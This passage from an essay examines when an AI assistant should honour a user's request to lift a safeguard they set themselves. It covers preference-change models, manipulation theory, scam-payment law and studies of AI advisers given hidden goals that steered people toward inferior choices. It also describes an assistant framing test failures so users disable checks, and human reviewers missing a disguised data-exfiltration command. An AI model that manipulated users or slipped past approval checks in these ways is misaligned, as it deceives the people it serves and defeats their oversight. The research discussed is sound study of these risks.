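It may be rational for the TRANSFER user to avoid thinking about whether to pay, even if they would decide to pay after thinking it over. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution even if doing so would lead one to drop it. It is irrational, however, to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should drop it and then keep it anyway. For example, the commander of a ship under attack might decide to fire missiles across a whole arc instead of spending time calculating exactly where the attacker is. Reconsidering that decision might show the commander how to use fewer missiles, but it would take time needed for the next attack.

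The example shows that refusing to reconsider can save time, but a tempted person often has plenty of time. Holton defends the refusal mainly on practical grounds, since people who tend not to reopen their resolutions when tempted generally do better at reaching their long-term goals.

In Holton's book, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. Liberman (2016) objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. Someone who wants the watch badly enough will also want to be less strict about reconsidering.

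Giving the rule to an assistant partly answers this objection, because the assistant now holds the second intention and, unlike the user, isn't tempted by the watch. But the user can argue with the assistant, and a model that reopens the question for every sincere argument loses most of this advantage.

Judgment shift is a reason to give less weight to what the tempted person says about the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule was good, since people also set rules in bad moments.

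### Models of people whose preferences change

Computer scientists have tried to state the problem precisely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case very like TRANSFER. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well. Alice would end up content with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

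The standard model of an AI system's decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. A single, fixed reward function scores each step.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with a person's state of mind, θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, a step's score is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a the action and s′ the resulting state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same step can score differently under different values of θ, and if no policy is best under all of them, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous.

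In their first example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The original Bob scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the believer scores each step at −100 if the system leaves him alone and 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Leaving the believer alone returns him to his original state of mind.

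Suppose Bob starts in his original state of mind and the system acts three times. If it always leaves him alone, he scores every step at 10, for a total of 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he hates the first step (−100) but, as a believer, loves the next two (100 each), for a total of 100. A system that maximizes the sum of how Bob feels at each moment will therefore convert him. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because converting him would total 0 (−100 + 100) and leaving him alone would total 20.

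Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores count. Applied to Bob over three steps, they give these results:

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Convert him (100 against 30) | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Convert him (300 against 30) | Ignores every earlier objection |
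| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone (30 against −300) | Locks in the starting preferences, good or bad |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave him alone | Rules out aiming for anything better than that natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
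| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Misses later costs, and still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

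Using the initial reward as the standard would leave Bob alone, which looks like the right answer, but it would keep him a believer forever if he had started as one. The standard can also push people away from their starting preferences. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wishes would talk him into poetry and keep him there, although he would be unhappy at every step.

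Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every state of mind. It then excludes any remaining policy if another would be better by the standards of one state of mind and no worse by the standards of the rest. Bob's original self prefers inaction to everything else, so only inaction passes.

The researchers then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once energized, she scores it at 100 and wishes the trainer would always nudge her. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana.

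The same is true of TRANSFER. Even if the assistant knew exactly how much the user valued the payment last week and how much they value it tonight, it couldn't tell from that which valuation should count. ParetoUD doesn't help much either, because its result depends on what inaction means. If inaction means that the money stays in the account, holding the payment is the safe choice. If inaction means what would have happened without an assistant, the user would have paid through the bank's app at 11:02, so holding the payment makes tonight's self worse off and only sending it passes.

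The researchers use these toy examples only to show that each notion can fail. The examples don't measure how often real assistants would go wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about which of their future preferences should count. That is a serious limitation for safeguards, since "even if I insist" is such a preference.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to fill this gap. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to their broad values. The system would still try to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them:

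- It must not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person must be able to endorse the result when looking back.
- It must not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- It must not worsen their factual errors.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The last of these supports the wait in TRANSFER, because money left in the account can still be sent tomorrow. The layers also help describe the case, which may be a conflict between a momentary want and the person's view of themselves as careful. But Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end. This has the same weakness as the final-reward standard, because someone whose standards have slipped may look back happily on the choice. The limit on influence guards against this only if the system caused the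 slip, and in TRANSFER the watch shop may have caused it. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the measures and tolerances open, so an assistant couldn't yet apply it.

### Signs the assistant can observe

Without a formula or a reliable interview, the assistant has to rely on circumstantial evidence. A sign points to a change of mind only if it is more common among people who have really changed their minds than among people who are giving in. Suppose 90 out of 100 users who have really changed their minds offer a reason, but so do 80 out of 100 who are giving in. Hearing a reason then multiplies the odds of a real change of mind by only 9/8.

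**New information** is the best sign of a change of mind, if it arose after the user set the rule and bears on the rule's purpose. A repair bill dated this afternoon shows that the user's circumstances have changed, though their values may be unchanged. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change in someone's beliefs about the world should normally count as a change in what they value. If the assistant can check the information, it doesn't have to judge the user's state of mind. A deadline on a tempting offer doesn't count, since a waiting period is meant for such offers.

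An unsupported reason is weak evidence of a change of mind, because people easily find reasons to give in to temptation. *We don't torture* (Holton, 2017) describes moral resolutions as a way of overcoming such rationalizations. A reason is stronger evidence if it addresses why the user made the rule, as in "I set the wait after a seller cheated me, and I've now inspected this car and met the owner." "It's my money" is weaker because it was equally true when the user set the rule.

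**The time since the user set the rule** can count for or against a real change of mind. An old rule is more likely to be out of date, and a reversal within a few days looks abrupt, but people who mistype a limit may correct it within a minute. How long the new wish has lasted is more useful evidence. For example, someone who raises the same purchase on Monday morning and again on Wednesday still wants it after two nights' sleep.

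**When the user asks** may reveal even more. If they ask to remove the waiting period at lunchtime on a Tuesday, with no payment pending, they face no particular temptation. The same request at 11 p.m. with a payment pending is much weaker evidence that they have reconsidered the rule. The late hour should count for less than the pending payment. Holton relied on experiments in which willpower seemed to tire with use, so that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle. But when 23 laboratories ran a test of this kind in 2016, they found almost no effect.

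**What the user asks for** can also help distinguish the two. Someone who has changed their mind about a rule usually wants to change it for the future too, while someone who is giving in tends to want an exception. Holton's smoker sincerely wants to quit but reasons each time that one cigarette does little harm. A request to waive a safeguard "just this once" fits that pattern, but it also fits an emergency, so it is weak evidence of giving in unless other signs support it.

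**A request that matches the temptation the user foresaw** is the best evidence of a lapse. If the user wrote "I overspend on watches late at night" in the rule and then asks for a watch at 11 p.m., they have already told the assistant how to interpret the request. Even then, they might have calmly decided last month to buy this watch. This evidence helps little in TRANSFER, where the rule names no temptation.

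These signs are not independent, so the assistant shouldn't just count them. A deadline, a reason and a burst of urgency may all come from the same advertisement. It is more useful to look for one fact that would be hard to explain if the user were only giving in, such as the repair bill or last Monday's calm message about the same purchase.

### Does the user owe the assistant a reason?

Many users would object that the money and the rule are theirs, and that they don't have to explain themselves to software. A bank would soon fire a clerk who asked customers to explain why they had changed their minds since last week.

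For ordinary safeguards, the objection is right. If a user says "ask before deleting anything" and later says "stop asking about the newsletters", the assistant should stop asking about them. It can consider any signs it happens to see, but it shouldn't require a good explanation before it complies. Lang's proposal doesn't contradict this, because it concerns people who have chosen an adviser that will challenge them, which most people who connect an assistant to their email have not done.

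Demanding explanations also has practical drawbacks. The $4,000 may be for a divorce lawyer, a clinic or a relative's bail, and the user may not want to tell the company that runs the assistant. Someone who writes slowly, or in a second language, would have a harder time getting at their own money than someone who writes fluently. All of these users would be burdened to get answers that, if Holton is right, don't reliably distinguish a change of mind from temptation.

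A self-binding instruction weakens the objection, because the user asked the assistant not to take their word for it. But the TRANSFER user asked only for a day's wait and did not agree to be questioned. The assistant can mention that the payment can go out tomorrow night and that the user can say if something urgent has come up. If the user doesn't offer a reason, the assistant doesn't need to know what the $4,000 is for.

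## Requests made under manipulation or pressure

Temptation can change what users want, but other people can also change it on purpose. When the TRANSFER user writes "forget the wait, send $4,000 now", a caller, a relative or the assistant itself may have talked them into it, and an identity check would not reveal that.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Ordinary persuasion gives people reasons and evidence and leaves the judgment to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that the persuader is open about the goal and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. If the TRANSFER user wants to skip the wait after a friend points out that a car has passed its inspection, that is persuasion. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, usually by a threat. Manipulation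 leaves the options in place but, in the philosopher Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Philosophers disagree about how manipulation works. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes accounts based on hidden influence, trickery or pressure.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden, on this definition, if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A shopping site that works out when a user is tired and shows them a watch at that moment would be a clear case. But most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Some defenders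 of the definition reply that the manipulator's intention is what has to be hidden. However, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it.

On the trickery account, manipulators get people to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or a fixation on something that hardly matters. Its supporters disagree about whether the state must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator must believe it is. Suppose the TRANSFER user's brother sincerely believes a worthless investment is good and frightens the user into investing tonight. He manipulates the user if the state must actually be faulty, but not if he must believe it is.

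The pressure account covers influence that makes refusing unpleasant or gives it bad consequences, but still leaves a reasonable person able to refuse. Influence too strong for any reasonable person to refuse would be coercion. One standard example of pressure is a patient who takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor.

These accounts give different results for a cousin who phones the TRANSFER user five times in one evening to ask for $4,000. The cousin hides nothing, says nothing untrue and plays no other trick, so the calls are manipulation only under the pressure account. A shop that displays the $4,000 watch next to a $12,000 one to make the first look cheap puts no pressure on anyone, but the influence is probably hidden.

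According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent but disagree about which influences are manipulative. For waivers, it may help to ask whether the user would withdraw the request after learning what had influenced them and how. Someone tricked into thinking they are rescuing their savings from thieves would, so their waiver is invalid. Most watch buyers wouldn't reverse their purchase after learning how the display had influenced them, so hidden influence alone doesn't void a waiver.

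This test doesn't help in the cousin's case, because the user already knows about the calls. Noggle theorizes that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment (akrasia). If that is right, the assistant has the same difficulty as with a tempted user. Ordinary nagging probably leaves the waiver valid, since people often give in to relatives knowingly and accept responsibility for it.

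A serious threat makes consent invalid, but that alone doesn't mean the assistant should refuse. A robber who forces a user to send money gains no right to it, but the user may desperately want the assistant to send it, and a refusal could get them hurt. A user who has been tricked into paying is in a different position, because the payment defeats their own purpose in making it.

### When the genuine customer orders the payment

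Banks have dealt with deceived customers for years. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks a customer into ordering a transfer. The instruction is sincere and comes from the account holder, but following it would badly harm them.

In 2018, a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The fraudster posed as a representative of the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Quincecare Duty* (2023). Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) recounts that a police officer warned the couple about the fraud at their home, but they went to a branch of Barclays anyway. They believed they were moving the money to "safe accounts". According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), the husband falsely told the cashier he had dealt with the receiving company before. The bank phoned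 Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both.

Philipp later sued Barclays, arguing that the bank should have refused the payment if it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding her. The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could have such a duty, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* in July 2023. It held that if the account is in credit, the bank must carry out a clear instruction promptly unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, and that it is not the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise.

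Mrs Philipp relied on earlier cases in which someone with authority over a customer's account used that authority to defraud the customer. Banks must make inquiries if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this, because customers don't authorize their agents to defraud them. Those cases are about whether the customer gave the instruction, and Mrs Philipp plainly had. She also argued that her instruction did not reflect her true intention. Irish Legal News' *UK bank wins appeal against finding of duty not to carry out* quotes the court's reply that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still an intention.

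*Philipp* seems to conflict with the view that people can't waive a protection without knowing what they are giving up. But the court was deciding whether the bank had broken its contract by obeying the customer's instruction. An instruction can protect the bank that follows it even if the customer would have withdrawn it on learning the truth. So *Philipp* is good authority on who bears the loss, but weaker guidance on what a well-designed assistant should do before the money leaves the account.

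The court also noted that a bank could agree in its contract not to make a payment if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a third party had tricked the customer. Barclays' standard terms included no such provision. The rule in TRANSFER is similar, except that the user wrote it and it doesn't require anyone to detect a trick. English banking law therefore makes obedience the default, much as OpenAI does, but allows an earlier agreement to change it.

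The judges left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse victims. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 had just provided for compulsory reimbursement, though not for international payments like Mrs Philipp's. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of scam transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. Regulations that took effect the same month let a bank hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

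Unlike refusing payments, reimbursement can help customers who were deceived without overruling those who weren't. It also gives banks a financial reason to look for scams. A company that runs an AI assistant may have no such reason if the losses fall on its users or their banks. But if it had to refund every loss, it would have a reason to treat honest requests as suspicious.

### Singapore's restriction orders

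In Singapore, victims transferred the money themselves in 86% of scams in the first half of 2024. Police could not stop them even when the deception was obvious, according to Dawn's *Singapore anti scam law allows police to seize bank accounts* (2025). Since July 1, 2025, the Protection from Scams Act 2025 has let police order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit.

Police can issue a restriction order only if they reasonably believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2025). China Daily (2025) reported that orders are a last resort after other attempts to convince the person have failed. They go to seven major retail banks by default. Minister of State Sun Xueling told parliament that police should impose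 or lift them within hours (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025).

An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, for a maximum of 180 days. Meanwhile, the person can apply to the police for access to money to live on and pay bills. The person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal, according to Rajah & Tann Asia.

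The law requires police to have grounds for suspecting a scammer, so they can't restrict an account just because its owner is spending foolishly. The last-resort condition is more troubling because, although it protects people whom a conversation could convince, it also means that police use the power on people who still disagree with them. Someone whose fiancé abroad is real will disagree as firmly as someone whose fiancé is invented, so police could restrict the wrong person. An appeal to the head of the force that issued the order is a fairly weak check on that mistake. Judging the law would therefore require a count of the people whom police restricted wrongly, as well as the amount of money saved.

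An AI assistant usually has much less evidence than the police, who can interview the person and investigate the recipient, so it should not impose anything like a 30-day restriction based only on its own suspicion.

### TRANSFER with a caller on the line

Suppose someone phones the TRANSFER user at 10:40 p.m. and claims to work in the fraud department of the user's bank. The caller says that thieves are emptying the account and that the user must move $4,000 to a safe one. The caller also says that the assistant may be "part of the breach", so if it asks what the money is for, the user should say it is for a family emergency. The user types the request at 11 p.m.

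Asking the user to confirm would probably achieve nothing, as it did in *Philipp*. Asking what the money is for could even help the caller, since the user would give a prepared answer that might reassure the assistant. The assistant has to look for other signs, all of which also appear in requests from users who are not being manipulated.

| What the assistant might see | Innocent users who look the same | What asking about it costs |
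|---|---|---|
| The user has never paid this recipient | Anyone buying a used car or paying a new landlord | A few seconds, and most people expect the question |
| The user is on a phone call while typing | Someone taking down a plumber's account details | Little time, but the caller may dictate the answer |
| The user mentions a "safe account" | Someone who calls their savings account that | Very little |
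| The stated purpose doesn't match the recipient | Someone paying a builder who uses a personal account | A minute or two, and some privacy |
| The user wants to hide the payment from family | Someone planning a surprise, or leaving a violent partner | Possibly their safety, if the partner can read the screen |

If scams are rare among these requests, even a good warning sign will appear mostly in requests from people who are not being scammed. Suppose a scammer is behind one in every 1,000 requests to skip a waiting period, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the scam requests and 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, the sign will appear in 80 from scam victims and 4,995 from other users, so more than 98% of the requests with the sign will not involve a scam.

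Suppose the assistant responds to the sign with a warning that takes a minute to read. Innocent users lose about 83 hours in total. If a quarter of the 80 victims stop, and each was about to send $4,000, the warning saves $80,000, which seems well worth those hours. Refusing every flagged payment would save up to $320,000, but it would also block nearly 5,000 people from using their own money. The figures are invented, but the comparison will look much the same whenever scams are rare, so a sign far too weak to justify a refusal can easily justify a warning.

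The warning should tell the user something the caller doesn't want them to know. For example, the assistant could say that a real bank doesn't ask customers to move money to keep it safe, and suggest that the user hang up and call the number on the back of their card. The user doesn't have to explain anything or admit to having been fooled. If they really are buying a car, they can ignore the warning.

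A warning won't always work. The Philipps went ahead even after a police officer had warned them. The rule in TRANSFER doesn't depend on convincing the user, and that is a strong reason for people to set one before anybody calls. The caller may try to keep the user frightened overnight, but that is harder than keeping them on the phone for 20 minutes.

### The assistant's own influence

In REPOSITORY, removing the test checks would make the assistant's task easier. The assistant might comply with a rule like the one in *Edwards*, and never propose removing them, yet still describe the problem in a way that leads the user to propose it. "The test checks are blocking the release" and "two tests fail because the new code charges some customers twice" could both be accurate reports of the same failure, but the first is much more likely to lead the user to ask for the checks to be turned off.

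It isn't obvious that this would be manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface for exposing manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. It may be impossible to tell whether a model has such an objective or has just learned phrasing that gets approvals. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this difficulty by defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons for them to do what one wants. An assistant that used the first sentence because it usually works would fit this definition fairly well.

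An assistant has to choose some phrasing for its report, just as a surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, but this doesn't excuse choosing the phrasing for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a job applicant still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview.

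Several recent experiments have measured how much AI systems can influence people's decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in September 2026. The 233 participants considered a financial or emotional decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. Another had instructions with a hidden goal, scored as 100 points if the user chose a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics.

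The advisers with hidden goals multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still found these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% called the two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. An earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), had already reported that adding the tactics did not increase the harm.

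The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile. The researchers deliberately gave the advisers a bad goal, so the experiment shows what such a goal can do but not how often real assistants have one. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users would notice manipulation. An assistant rewarded for finishing tasks could have a similar but milder incentive to manipulate users whenever a safeguard slows it down.

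Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the financial task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with some participants and to avoid deception with others. A control group read cards that favored one of the funds.

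People in both chat groups were more likely than the control group to switch to the promoted fund and to stake a small bonus on their choice. The two chat groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. The results were weaker for health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The comparison can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument, or either from the effect of having a conversation at all.

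In the conversations about public policy, another model checked the responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of those from the other version. But the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds, so removing them from an assistant's messages would be worthwhile but wouldn't guarantee that the user's waiver was their own idea.

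In the study closest to REPOSITORY, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis use Claude Code to estimate whether an advice program for farms worked and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis required four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

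The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a side, an agent that favored the other option made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

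Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the study doesn't show that experts would accept a bad option as readily. The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preferences on the four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, but this analysis was exploratory. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a direct effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

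The results of Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) matter for waivers because whether to drop a test check for one release is often a judgment call. The paper begins from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. If they instead mostly adopt the agent's view without noticing, a programmer who says "turning the checks off was my idea" may be sincere but wrong. A log of the conversation would be better evidence, because it would show whether the assistant had repeatedly described the checks as an obstacle before the user suggested removing them.

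The assistant could also show the user the test results along with its summary, or a second model that gains nothing from the waiver could write the summary. A stricter standard for waivers that make the assistant's own work easier would also help, since agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack.

An assistant can also manipulate users into keeping a safeguard. It might tell the TRANSFER user that their children will suffer if they pay, or hide the option to cancel the rule behind six screens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help.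 An assistant can almost always help honestly by stating the risk once and not repeating it.

### Suspicion as a pretext

Critics object that nearly every request has some outside influence behind it, such as an advertisement, a spouse or an article the user read that morning. If any influence made a waiver suspect, an assistant could overrule anyone about anything and claim to be protecting their autonomy. It could even treat the user's protests as further evidence of manipulation, since people who have been deceived also protest. Whoever runs the assistant may also prefer refusals because they rarely cause a public scandal.

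The objection to refusing a request because the user seems influenced is largely right. A bank clerk who refused a withdrawal for that reason would be insufferable, and an assistant that did the same would repeat the mistake with millions of people. *Philipp* protects customers as well as banks, since a bank that has no business judging its customers' payments can't refuse to make them because the customers seem gullible.

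But the objection is strongest when the assistant's suspicion is vague. Nobody can refute a claim about the user such as "You don't seem yourself tonight." The user can check a specific claim about the recipient, such as "This account doesn't belong to your bank," and may find that the assistant is wrong. An assistant should act only on suspicions that the user can check in this way, and should tell the user what they are. It also shouldn't treat disagreement as evidence of manipulation, since users whom nobody has deceived will disagree too.

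An assistant that suspects someone is manipulating a user into sending money can warn the user that the receiving account looks suspicious, even if the suspicion is probably wrong, because the user can still decide to send it. Refusing to send the money overrules the user, so it needs a better basis than the assistant's opinion of who has been talking to them.

In TRANSFER, the user's own rule provides one, and an assistant that follows it needn't accuse the user of having been fooled. Without the rule, a user who has read the warning and still wants to pay is in Mrs Philipp's position. Some of these users will lose their savings. But an assistant that stopped them all would also stop the many more who had good reasons to pay, because it couldn't reliably tell them apart.

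## Confirming, delaying or narrowing a waiver

An assistant that can't tell a sound request from one the user will regret can do something between sending the $4,000 and refusing. It can ask again in the chat, confirm outside the conversation (second-channel confirmation), or hold the payment for a fixed time (a cooling-off delay). It can also lift the rule for one payment only, do the part of the job that the user can undo, or leave the last step to the user.

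| Response | When it fits | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm in the chat | The user may have forgotten the safeguard or misunderstood what the act will do | Someone else is typing, or the user has already made up their mind |
| Confirm by a second channel | The loss would be large and an impostor could be typing | The real user is being hasty or has been deceived |
| Delay | The wish may pass, and waiting costs little | The act is worthless tomorrow |
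| Waive once | The user's reason covers one occasion | The user is tired of the rule itself |
| Do the reversible part | The job has a clear point after which nobody can undo it | The first step already does the harm, as when a private file reaches a stranger |
| Leave the act to the user | The user can easily do it without the assistant | The user depends on the assistant, for example because of a disability |

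### How often people catch a bad action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies asking for approval as the most common safeguard in today's agents. It is also weak. Claude Code users reject far fewer permission prompts than plans, and only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command.

The setting was artificial. A research vendor hired the testers, who knew that someone was assessing them but not on what, and nothing dangerous would run whatever they clicked. Anthropic's classifier, whose mistakes about scope were discussed earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone.

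People are much better at catching threats when they expect them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. But roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were supposed to spot them. At work, a person may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one appears.

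The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. They were best at spotting openly destructive commands, missing 11.7% of them. The threat they missed most often, at 64.7%, was a command with an innocent name that ran a script sending data to an outside server, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the script did. "Send $4,000" is similar because the words are ordinary and the danger depends on who receives the money.

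Writing rules in advance doesn't help much if the rules only require the agent to ask, because users may approve actions they should refuse. Yan compared three systems by having 113 people each supervise the same simulated day, on which an agent tried seven actions outside its task. People who had set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than an automatic reviewer. Under the users' own rules, 148 overreaching actions went through, and the users had approved 133 of them when asked. The systems differed in several ways, so the rules themselves may not have caused the gap.

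### Asking a better question

Part of the trouble is that prompts sometimes don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files.

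Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so a prompt showing only the next step gives the user no reason to object.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restriction.

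| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the restriction quoted first and the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

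Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last prompt's adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the short description, and turned down slightly more legitimate actions.

For TRANSFER, a prompt of the last kind might read, "Last week you asked me to hold anything over $500 for a day, even if you insisted. This would send $4,000 to an account you have never paid, and the bank may be unable to get it back." This prompt would help a user who had forgotten the rule or misread the amount. It would probably help a hasty user less than the study suggests, because the volunteers were checking an agent's actions against a restriction, whereas this user knows about the restriction and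 wants it lifted.

The timing of a confirmation request also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the work, found the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it.

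In the model, a mistake means time spent redoing work. That is true of a badly filled spreadsheet but not of a sent payment, so an assistant also needs to ask just before any irreversible step. For the rest of the job, users will probably give one question about the whole plan more attention than twenty about its parts, if Claude Code users are typical. Their approval then covers only that plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

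### Choosing a second channel

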